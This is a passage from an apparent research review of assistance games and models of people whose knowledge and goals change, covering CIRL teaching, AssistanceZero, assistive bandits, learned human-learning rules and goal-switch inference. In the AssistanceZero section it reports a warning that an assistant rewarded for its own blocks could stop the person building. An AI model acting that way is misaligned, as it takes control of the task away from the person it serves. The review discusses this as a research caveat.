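In an assistance game, the person often does better by teaching the robot than by acting as if they were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour would conclude only that $\theta$ is below one half and make 90 staples,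 worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people showing a robot how to move around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot estimated the reward function more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. In one example, the efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned almost nothing about another good spot.

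### Two shapes and two blocks

Teaching can also determine whether the person gets what they want at all. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person moves first, and each correct block earns a point while each wrong one loses a point.

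| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if the goal is wide | Reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if alone expects someone who wants the wide shape to always do this, and someone who wants the tall shape to do it half the time. Its probability for wide rises to $0.2/(0.2+0.4)$, or one third, so it still puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would also have completed the tall shape. The person therefore has no move that leads to the wide shape, however rational the robot assumes they are.

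Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person expects it to reason this way but sometimes pick the worse option. With the robot's $\beta$ set to 1, someone who wants tall can expect 1.76 points by starting on top and 1.32 by starting at the side. Someone who wants wide can expect 0.68 at the side and −0.24 on top. Starting at the side therefore signals wide, and a robot that works this out responds correctly. Even if people who wanted tall started at the side one time in ten, the robot's belief in wide would rise from 20% to 71%.

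The solution can make things worse if the person isn't teaching. Suppose the 20% belief is accurate, so four people in five want tall, and half of those start at the side because either first move suits them. The teaching-aware robot would build the wrong shape in 40% of games, while the simpler one would be wrong in 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot still gives people more control, since each shape now has a first move that leads the robot to build it. That seems right for people who learn the convention, but the paper reports only calculations and no trials with people.

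### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks, and only the person knows what the house should look like. Both earn a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

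A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. The assistant would then earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the person's goal from choosing the assistant's actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, in a search adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. The assistant trained with a simulated person that combined search with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 building sessions.

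With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3% and reduced them to 241. In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one wrong block, AssistanceZero broke others like it.

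This is the best evidence that assistance games can work with complicated goals and real people. But the experimenters chose the houses, so participants had no reason to change their minds. The scoring also depends on the house staying the same. The points add up to total progress towards the finished house, but if the design changed halfway through, blocks that had earned points could become wrong.

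### A fixed task behind a changing request

People usually don't start with a full specification of what they want, or at least don't describe one. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) models a user whose request develops while the task behind it stays the same. The state at turn $t$ is $(x^*, i_t, h_t)$, where $x^*$ is the true specification, $i_t$ is the part of it the user has expressed or worked out so far, and $h_t$ is the conversation. In one case, $x^*$ is a particular toy excavator, and the user begins by saying they need something to keep a child busy. The assistant's questions affect how $i_t$ develops, but the assistant cannot change $x^*$.

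Dai and colleagues used language models to play the users and tested 14 other models as assistants. Each assistant had to pick the true task out of 15 candidates, so random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. Starting from the vaguest requests, the assistants averaged 22% on shopping, 28% on professional work and 32% on computer tasks. The assistants included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, so current models may do better with more reasoning.

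Fifty people also took the assistant's role, for five products and with more specific opening requests. They picked correctly 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. With standard errors of six or seven points, that gap could be due to chance. Giving the models the conversations that people had conducted had a clearer effect. Their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%, so the models could work out what the user wanted once someone had asked better questions.

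The test needs a fixed $x^*$, because without one there would be no correct answer to score against. Fixing $x^*$ also limits what the test can cover. Dai and colleagues say their simulated users don't capture people whose preferences drift, who contradict themselves or who are truly unsure what they want.

### One reward function from many comparisons

The usual way of training chatbots on human preferences also assumes a single objective. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward function $r$ to their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption behind this, which is that some function $r^*$ exists such that for any prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

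$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well on the fitted function.

If 60% of the choices favour code with tests, the fitted difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. That difference would be the same if each person chose tests 60% of the time, if 60% of people always wanted tests and the rest never did, or if everyone wanted tests until they changed their minds 60% of the way through. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling different people's comparisons produces a score that depends on how developers sampled and combined them, and direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, has the same problem.

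Assuming a fixed objective is convenient here because it lets developers pool comparisons made by different people at different times. Defenders of assistance games can fairly say that this kind of training keeps the weaker half of their idea, the assumption of a single objective. As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, it doesn't encourage the chatbot to stay uncertain about what a particular user wants.

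### When one goal is enough

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games still optimise for a fixed model of human preferences. The assistant can be unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether they have one. This objection is serious when $\theta$ represents everything a person values, but has less force when $\theta$ is the folder someone wants to open.

Defenders can reply that many tasks are short enough to have one goal. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, explicitly fix the true goal in a game where a helper opens doors for someone heading to one of two places. In their worked example, the probability the helper assigns to the correct place rises from 50% to about 80% after a few steps. The helper fetches the key to a door on the way, which shortens the route from 17 steps to 11. Few people would change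 their destination in 11 steps. They can still change their route, so when a door opens, the helper starts interpreting their movements afresh, because they may now take a different path to the same place.

The same reply can apply to longer projects if the assistant divides them into episodes. Fern and colleagues' model already allows a new goal at the start of each episode, so the client's call on Wednesday evening could begin a new one. But if the assistant doesn't know about the call, it will keep combining Monday's evidence with Friday's, like the fixed-aim assistant in the five-day example.

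Dividing the week into episodes also doesn't help if the programmer isn't sure what they want. In CIRL, the person knows $\theta$ from the first move and can teach it. But on Monday the programmer hardly knew the payments library, and may have had little idea how much testing the code needed. In the assistive bandit, a later variant of the assistance game, the person learns the value of their options by trying them.

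## Models of a person whose knowledge changes

When a programmer is still finding out how much testing they want, some of their early requests are experiments. An assistant that treats every request as a statement of what the programmer wants will draw the wrong conclusions from these experiments.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how to help someone in this position. They start from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among $N$ options, or "arms" (after the levers of slot machines). Each arm pays out at random around an average that the player doesn't know. The assistive version puts an assistant between the player and the arms. In each round:

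1. The person asks for an arm, $h_t$, in light of the payouts so far.
2. The assistant chooses an arm, $a_t$, which may differ from the request.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant chose and what it paid. The assistant never sees the payout.

The payout represents how much the person likes the result, so only they can observe it. Chan and colleagues score the pair by its regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm:

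$$\bar R(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_i})$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm, and $\mu_{a_i}$ is the average payout of the arm chosen in round $i$. These averages stay fixed, like the objective in an assistance game, but neither the person nor the assistant knows them at the start. The person's knowledge changes with every payout, and the assistant affects it by choosing which arm's payout the person experiences next.

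### When help is possible

Chan and colleagues prove that if the person already knew what they liked and only occasionally asked for the wrong arm, the assistant could keep total regret finite, however long the game lasted, by choosing the arm they had asked for most. Helping a person who is still learning is harder, because even a player who sees every payout has regret that grows at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the assistant sees less than that player does.

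The assistant can still help in the long run under a fairly weak condition: the person must ask most often for the arm with the highest average reward so far. The assistant tries every arm on a schedule, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise chooses the person's most frequent request. The scheduled trials give the person experience they might have missed, and the average regret per round falls to zero.

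Without the trials, the pair can get stuck with the worse option. Suppose a familiar testing tool works half the time and a new one would work 70% of the time. The programmer, who knows only the first figure, tries the new tool once and then uses whichever has worked better so far. If that first trial fails, which has a 30% chance of happening, the programmer goes back to the familiar tool, and an assistant that follows the most frequent request (or the latest, in a tie) will never try the new one again. The assistant then gets more evidence every day that the programmer prefers the familiar tool.

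### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

One simple way to play a bandit is to stay with an arm after it works and switch after it fails. Without an assistant, a programmer who follows this rule will use the better of the two testing tools only about 63% of the time, however long they continue. But the rule is very useful when an assistant runs the tools, because the programmer's requests reveal every result. The programmer asks for the same tool again if it worked and for the other one if it failed. The assistant can therefore choose as well as if it had seen the results itself.

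A more careful learner's requests reveal less about what the person has just observed. Someone who has seen the new tool work forty times will probably ask for it again after one failure, which is sensible but leaves the assistant unaware of the failure. Chan and colleagues show that this limits how well any assistant can do. For an assistant to choose the wrong arm with probability at most $f$, the person's requests must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which of the $N$ arms is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits.

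To test this, they trained assistants for several kinds of simulated learner in games with four arms, 50 rounds and payouts of zero or one. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward compared with the learner playing alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant has the right model of their learning | Assistant assumes they already know the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with a random choice one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
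| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person who switched after every loss gained the most, with regret falling to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone. The worse result in the bottom row comes from imperfect training, since an assistant that copied every request would have done no harm. Assuming that the person already knew the best arm made results worse for four of the five learners.

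Assuming the wrong kind of learning can also do harm. The learner in the top row did worse with every assistant trained for someone else. But the assistant trained for that learner helped all of the first four learners, so a designer may not need to get the rule exactly right. The people in Chan and colleagues' tests were all simulated and could communicate only by asking for an arm, whereas a programmer can also say that the tool failed.

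In another version of the game, the assistant could either choose an arm itself or let the person choose. The trained assistant first tried different arms for the person, then let them choose, and then kept choosing the arm they had picked. When it assumed that the person already knew what they liked, it skipped the first stage.

### What a change of mind reveals

Someone who is learning can reveal more about what they want than an expert does. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons, each of which produces an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer their taste in fruit from their choices. A learner who gets an apple from the first button will tend to press it again if they like apples, and to try the other if they don't.

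To use this evidence, an observer needs to follow the person's learning. Giles and Chan's method does this separately for each reward function the person might have. It calculates how rewarding the person's experiences so far would have been under that function, updates a simulated learner accordingly, and checks how well the learner predicts what the person does next. The method then assigns more probability to the reward functions whose learners predict well.

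The method was tested on simulated people walking around a 5 × 5 grid, with 25 possible reward functions. When people chose rather randomly ($\beta = 2$), learners could reveal more about their reward functions than experts, but when they chose reliably ($\beta = 10$), experts revealed more. The observer also needed the right model of the person. If it modeled a learner as an expert, or an expert as a learner, it assigned the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 walks. Errors in the details of the learning rule usually worsened the inference much less.

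The errors were largest in the earliest walks, so researchers have a reason to let people practise before recording them. But if an assistant starts work on the programmer's first day, understanding the programmer matters most in that early period. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) describes another way to use early behaviour, which is to estimate the learner's policy repeatedly as it changes and then fit a reward function to the estimates. So far, this has been done only in simple simulations of motion planning.

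### Fitting the rule by which people learn

Chan and colleagues, like Giles and Chan, choose the learning rule themselves, but nobody knows the rule that real people follow. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, by Ran Tian and colleagues, tries to infer that rule from records of people learning. Its main example is someone who steers a robot arm for the first time and misjudges how it will respond.

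The model gives the person an internal model $\theta_H$, a set of numbers that can represent their idea of how the robot moves, their preferences about how to do a task, or their current goal. It changes by a rule $f_L$:

$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L(\theta_H^0,\ x^{0:t+1},\ u_H^{0:t})$$

Here $\theta_H^0$ is the person's initial idea, $x^{0:t+1}$ are the states of the world they have seen, including the latest, and $u_H^{0:t}$ are their actions. The person chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, as if their current idea were correct. Tian and colleagues also assume that the person ignores the robot's contributions and reacts only to the resulting states.

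The next step is to find a rule $f_L^\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, that makes the recorded actions as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\phi,\,\theta_H^0}\ \sum_{\text{recordings}}\ \sum_{t} \log P(u_H^t \mid x^t;\, \theta_H^t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_H^{t+1} = f_L^\phi(\theta_H^0,\ x^{0:t+1},\ u_H^{0:t})$$

Clumsy first attempts are useful evidence about a person's goals and misunderstandings. A beginner who keeps stopping short of the target probably wants to reach it but overestimates how far the arm will move. If later attempts get closer, how they improve is evidence about how the person learns.

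Solving this exactly is impractical because the person's idea can change at every step, and for each new idea the computer has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem to find the whole plan of someone who believed it. It has to do this at every step of every recording, and again for each candidate rule. To improve a candidate efficiently, it also has to calculate how each plan would change if the person's idea were slightly different.

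A linear-quadratic approximation makes those plans easy to compute. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, $x^{t+1} \approx Ax^t + Bu_H^t$, and that the penalties for distance from the target and for effort grow with the square of each. Control engineers have long known that the best action under these assumptions is $u_H^* = -K_\theta x$, where the matrix $K_\theta$ depends on what the person believes. Tian and colleagues could also calculate how this formula changes with $\theta_H$, which let them improve the learning rule in small steps.

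Suppose an operator is moving an arm that is one unit from a target and believes that it moves exactly as far as they push ($B = 1$). If the operator weighs distance and effort equally, their best push is 0.62, which they expect to leave the arm 0.38 from the target. If the arm actually responds half as strongly, it stops 0.69 away. An operator who has learned this would push 0.78 from the same starting point. An observer who sees the pushes grow from 0.62 to 0.78 can infer that the operator's estimate of $B$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

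The approximation limits what the person can believe about the robot, but not how they learn. Tian and colleagues model the learning rule with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It takes in the sequence of states and actions and predicts the person's next internal model. It can represent Bayesian updating, a habit of ignoring small errors, or a rule that no psychologist has described. But it needs a lot of data, and a rule learned on one task may not work on another.

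### Planning with the fitted rule

The robot can then include the person's internal model in the state it plans with, $s = (x, \theta_H)$. The transition function has to predict what the person will do, where the arm will go, and what the person will learn from seeing it. The robot trains its policy by reinforcement learning in simulations that use these predictions. If changing the person's internal model leads to more reward, the policy will tend to change it.

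For teaching, Tian and colleagues use a reward with two penalties:

$$r_R = -\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

The first grows as the person's idea gets further from the truth, $\theta^*$, and the second grows as the robot changes the person's command more. In the experiments, the executed command $u$ is halfway between the robot's and the person's commands. The robot therefore gains by teaching early and leaving the person alone once they understand.

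Tian and colleagues started with simulations because researchers can inspect a simulated person's internal model, but not a real person's. The simulated learners controlled either a spacecraft or a robot arm with a faulty motor. Some updated their internal models after every observation, and others only when an observation surprised them enough. Tian and colleagues fitted the rule to 50 demonstrations in each environment. As the rule fit the learners' actions better, it also predicted their internal models better.

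A robot that taught with the fitted rule corrected people's ideas significantly faster than practising alone did, and about as fast as a robot that knew the true rule. It usually stopped intervening once people understood. The exception was the arm with learners who ignored small surprises. These learners stopped improving before their ideas were quite right, and the robot kept intervening.

In a second set of simulations, people understood the robot but not the task. One person wanted to put an object in a tray but hadn't noticed that only one of the three trays had enough room. Another wanted to move straight to a cup, although coming down from above made a successful grasp more likely. The robot's reward depended only on the task and the amount of help, not on changing the person's mind. Even so, a robot that modeled people as able to learn put in more effort early, so that they came to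 want the better tray or route and needed less help later. A robot that modeled them as never changing resisted their commands for a while, then carried them out.

These simulations assume the robot knows which goal or route is best, so they don't test whether its judgement should override the person's. The tray example is also partly about knowledge, since the person presumably always wanted a tray with enough room. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the person's reward as fixed and only the subgoals as changing.

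### Ten people and a robot arm

In the study with real people, Tian and colleagues had participants steer a robot arm to four points on a table, in a diamond pattern, by pointing a finger at a webcam. Software made the arm drift to one side, so that it behaved like an unfamiliar robot. Twelve people practised without help, and their recordings provided the data for the learning rule. Ten others then tried the task with a robot that taught and with one that didn't, in random order and with a different direction of drift each time. They had three attempts of about a minute with each.

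The robot taught by exaggerating the drift at first, which made it easier to notice. In the teaching condition, people gave commands closer to the best possible ones ($F(1,19) = 12.943$, $p = 0.001$), but they did not feel they had improved more ($p = 0.689$) or understood the robot better ($p = 0.299$). Tian and colleagues suggest that the attempts may have been too short for people to notice a difference.

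The distance from the best command is a proxy for knowledge, which nobody could observe directly. It was measured while the robot was still changing the commands, and people weren't tested later on an arm that didn't help. Wu and colleagues found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI hints overestimated their later scores without hints, by an average of 0.22 on the study's measure of reward rate. Tian and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they scored what people did with their fingers, not where the arm went. But giving the right command while the robot is helping doesn't show that a person could manage alone.

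The twelve people whose data were used to fit the rule had all learned without help, but the robot used the rule to predict how people would learn from exaggerated drift. In the simulations, by contrast, the robot acted randomly during data collection, which gave the network examples of people learning from unusual movements. Teaching still worked, which is encouraging, but the study doesn't show how accurate the fitted rule was for these ten people. The rule describes an average learner. Tian and colleagues warn that if a real person has a bias the model leaves out, such as planning only a step or two ahead, the network will compensate for it and the robot may influence people in unintended ways.

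### Learning rules chosen in advance

Many models avoid needing so much data by assuming a learning rule. A common choice is Bayesian updating, which assumes that the person weighs each observation correctly, as the assistant does. This is easy to compute, but people often miss observations or consistently over- or underestimate things.

Tutoring software has long used a simpler rule called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it has four parameters: the probability that they know it at the start, the probability $\ell$ that they learn it at each opportunity to practise, the probability $s$ of a slip by someone who knows it, and the probability $g$ of a lucky guess by someone who doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that the student knows the skill, a correct answer changes it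 to

$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)g}$$

and the chance of learning from the attempt then raises it to $p' + (1-p')\ell$.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the programmer understands how the payments library handles repeated requests, and that $s = 0.1$, $g = 0.25$ and $\ell = 0.2$. One correct piece of code raises the probability to 69%, and a second raises it to 91%. If the first attempt is wrong, the probability falls only to 24%, because the programmer may have learned from the mistake. Each number has a plain meaning, so a teacher can question it, which would be hard to do with a transformer's weights.

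Later versions replace the four numbers with neural networks trained on many students' answers. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, trained three such networks on 12,800 students and tested them on another 1,600. The networks correctly predicted whether a student would get the next question right about 72% to 73% of the time. A baseline that ignored the individual student reached 66.5%, so using a student's history helped only a little. General language models did no better than the baseline, though the ones tested were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, similarly found that a specialised network's estimates of what students knew moved steadily in the right direction, while a language model's estimates often moved in the wrong one.

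Knowledge tracing learns from right and wrong answers and can't take in what a tutor says, which limits it as a model of a person in a conversation. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated students that can. They trained a language model on records from many students, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals. This also addresses one of the limits of Tian and colleagues' rule, since the model can describe a particular person without getting all its data from them. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 playing the part of the student. After a tutor's explanation, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

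The 91% score is weaker evidence about learning than it seems. The chess records came from ordinary online games, and a language model wrote the explanations afterwards, so the real players never read them. The score rewards a simulator for accepting good advice, whether or not the player would have accepted it. Such a simulator can still be useful for training a tutor. Chess experts rated a tutor trained with these simulators as more accurate and more personalised than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

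### Coaches that step back

Robotics researchers have recently combined assumed learning rules with the kind of planning that Tian and colleagues proposed. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI coach for people learning to race drones. The coach mixes an expert autopilot's commands with the learner's and sets how much help to give at each moment.

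The learner's skill is a hidden level between 0 and 1. After a success it can go up or down, and after a failure it can go up. The designers assumed that beginners gain most from successes and skilled pilots from failures, and they varied the exact probabilities during the coach's training to expose it to many kinds of learner. With real pilots, the coach uses Bayes' rule to estimate skill from how quickly they fly each part of the course. The coach's reward depends on how well the learner would fly without it, while the learner's depends on flying well now. Because their rewards differ, this is not an assistance game.

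Wang and colleagues tested 33 people, 11 with each of three coaches, on laps before and after about 40 minutes of training. Lap times fell by 27.9% with the new coach, by 11.3% with one that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and by 6.2% with one that stepped in only to prevent failures. Only the drop with the new coach was statistically significant, but direct comparisons between the groups gave p-values from 0.09 to 0.16, so the study doesn't establish that the new coach was better than the others. Nobody practised without a coach, so it is unclear how much people would have improved alone. Still, the laps before and after training measured what people could do without the coach's help, which Tian and colleagues' study did not measure.

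Other recent models also make the person's skill depend on the help they get. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) guides people towards situations that should help them learn. It finds these situations by comparing how well people could expect to do with and without assistance. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), skill grows with independent work and decays when the person delegates. The paper describes its learning rule as a modelling choice, "not an empirical claim about the exact form of human learning". The same caution applies to most of the assumed learning rules, including the drone coach's.

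### Learning which questions to ask

An assumed rule can also describe how people come to know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models a shopper who has an ideal item but is aware of only some of the features that matter. The shopper can state a preferred price if asked, but needs to see examples of some other features and have others explained. For instance, someone who has never heard of lug depth can't say how deep they want the tread on their hiking boots.

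Twenty-five people who imagined shopping for a sweater behaved much like this. All of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. The study didn't measure whether they would have been happy with a sweater that matched the preferences they stated.

Saracay and colleagues then had five language models advise simulated shoppers who followed this rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but after a conversation of up to five turns the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% on any type of product. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples but didn't explain technical features unprompted, so shoppers never learned about some things that mattered to them.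 Newer models now exist and may explain more.

The simulated shoppers never forgot or changed a preference, which made them easier to help than real shoppers in at least that respect. Saracay and colleagues note that a real shopper might revise a settled preference.

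## Models of a person whose goals change

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives three possible explanations for why a woman walking down a street suddenly stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the same place as before, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished one errand and set off on the next. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal can't represent the second explanation.

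Baker and colleagues built a model for each explanation and compared it with people's guesses about where someone was heading. In all the models, people tend to take short routes, with some Boltzmann randomness. In the fixed-goal model, a detour can only be noise. In the switching model, the goal can change after any action with probability $\gamma$. In the subgoal model, the person may visit one other place on the way. They also tested a heuristic that infers the goal from the latest move alone. This is the switching model with $\gamma$ set so high that earlier goals provide no information about the current one.

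In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. The animation paused at various points, and people rated how likely each place was to be the goal. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the dot went round the wall, people thought B was less likely, because the gap would have been a shortcut to B. If the dot then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the highest probability.

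In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they watched a dot travel to the same place several times, often with the same detour, and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's answers.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
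|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Switching goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The switching model did best in the first two experiments. Its lead over the heuristic was small because most paths had an obvious goal. The two differed mainly when the latest move fit goals A and B equally well. In those cases, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the dot had gone round the wall, whereas the heuristic gave both goals about the same rating. In the third experiment, the switching model treated a repeated detour as repeated changes of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes in future.

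These results describe what observers assume about other people. The researchers designed the paths, so the experiments can't show how often real goals change. The observers' assumptions also varied with the question they were asked. In the same mazes, the best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.25 when people judged the current goal and 0.65 when they judged an earlier goal.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose someone in a kitchen wants either tea or coffee, and the assistant starts at even odds. Each action, such as taking down the teapot or the coffee jar, is four times as likely under the goal it fits as under the other. After five tea actions, a model that assumes the goal is fixed gives odds of $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of tea. If the person then changes their mind, each coffee action divides those odds by four. Five coffee actions bring the odds back to even, so the assistant favours coffee only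 after the sixth, when the coffee may already be made.

To follow a goal that can switch, the assistant can allow for a change before it weighs each new action, as the second assistant did in the five-day example. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, describe a version from earlier robotics research:

$$b_t(g) \;\propto\; P(a_t \mid s_t, g)\,\sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\, b_{t-1}(g')$$

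Here $b_t(g)$ is the assistant's belief that the person's goal is $g$ after action $a_t$, and $P(g \mid g')$ is the probability that someone whose goal was $g'$ now has goal $g$. With a 10% chance of switching at each step, the belief in tea after five tea actions is about 0.964. If the next action is a coffee action, the assistant updates this belief as follows:

1. It allows for a switch since the last action, which lowers the probability of tea to $0.9 \times 0.964 + 0.1 \times 0.036 = 0.871$.
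2. It multiplies the remaining 0.129 for coffee by four, because the action fits coffee four times as well. This gives 0.516.
3. It rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. The probability of tea is now $0.871/(0.871+0.516)$, or about 0.63.

A second coffee action lowers it to 0.27, so the assistant favours coffee after two actions instead of six. The next table compares this model with others with different chances of switching. At 50%, the person is as likely to switch as not, so only the latest action affects the assistant's estimate.

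| Actions so far | Never switches | 1% per step | 10% per step | 50% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tea | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Then one coffee | 0.996 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Then a second coffee | 0.985 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Then a third coffee | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

A model that reacts faster is also affected far more by a single stray action. Someone who still wants tea might move the coffee jar to reach the teapot. This hardly affects the fixed-goal model, but it lowers the 10% model's probability for tea from 0.96 to 0.63, and the person must take two more tea actions to bring it back above 0.9. If one in five of a tea drinker's actions looks like a coffee action, two consecutive actions will both look like coffee 4% of the time, and the assistant would then start making coffee for someone who still wants tea. The 10% model's probability for tea also never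 rises much above 0.96, however many tea actions the person takes, because the person might have just switched.

A constant chance of switching is a strong assumption. Someone who has just drunk three cups of tea is probably more likely to stop wanting tea. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) points out that a memoryless model can't represent changes that build up through fatigue or satiation. It replaces the constant chance with a neural network that keeps a running summary of what has happened and uses it to estimate the current intention. The network still couldn't predict a change of goal caused by a client's phone call unless the call affected something it could observe.

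### Which past actions still count

Giving all old evidence less weight can also discount actions that still matter. If a cook switches from a salad to a stew, the chopped vegetables are still useful. Ghose and colleagues built a robot that is designed to identify which past actions belong to the new goal.

The robot has a list of recipes and many possible ways to make each one. It tracks several subsets of the cook's past actions, each of which might belong entirely to the current recipe. As long as one of these subsets fits a recipe, the robot doesn't assume that the cook has switched recipes. When none fits, it infers that the cook has switched and looks for past actions that could belong to the new recipe, starting by dropping those that few recipes share. It then takes steps that would help with many of the remaining recipes, leaving the more revealing steps to the cook.

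Ghose and colleagues simulated cooks who started one of 30 recipes and switched once to another, for all 870 possible pairs. Their robot settled on the right recipe sooner than a robot that used the switching formula above, and it and the cook needed fewer extra steps. When the simulated cooks never switched, both robots settled on a recipe at about the same point. The comparison doesn't show how much the tracking of past actions contributed, because Ghose and colleagues' robot also chose actions that would reveal the cook's goal, while the other robot only watched.

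In a single demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a parfait by putting the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new robot soon detected the switch, but the other robot had trouble updating until the last step. Both the simulations and the demonstration relied on a complete list of recipes, strict turn-taking, and no repeated actions. A cook who wanted something not on the list would be harder to help.

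*GUIDER 2.0* (2026), a system for people who operate mobile robots, detects goal switches separately from inferring the goal itself. A neural network checks the operator's recent motion for signs of a switch within the last half-second, without being given the possible goals. Between switches, the system updates its beliefs about the target in the usual way. This lets it grow more confident while the operator seems to be heading for the same target, but it depends on the detector to identify a switch.

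### A lasting goal and the current task

If the programmer stops writing tests and opens the login page, they may no longer want tests, or they may just have moved on to the next item on their list. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) represents the person's lasting goal separately from their current subtask. The lasting goal is to complete a known set of subtasks, which the person and the assistant share between them. The assistant only has to infer which subtask the person is doing now.

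While the person works on a subtask, the assistant treats it as a fixed unknown and adds up the evidence. When the person finishes, it discards that evidence and forms a new belief about what they will do next:

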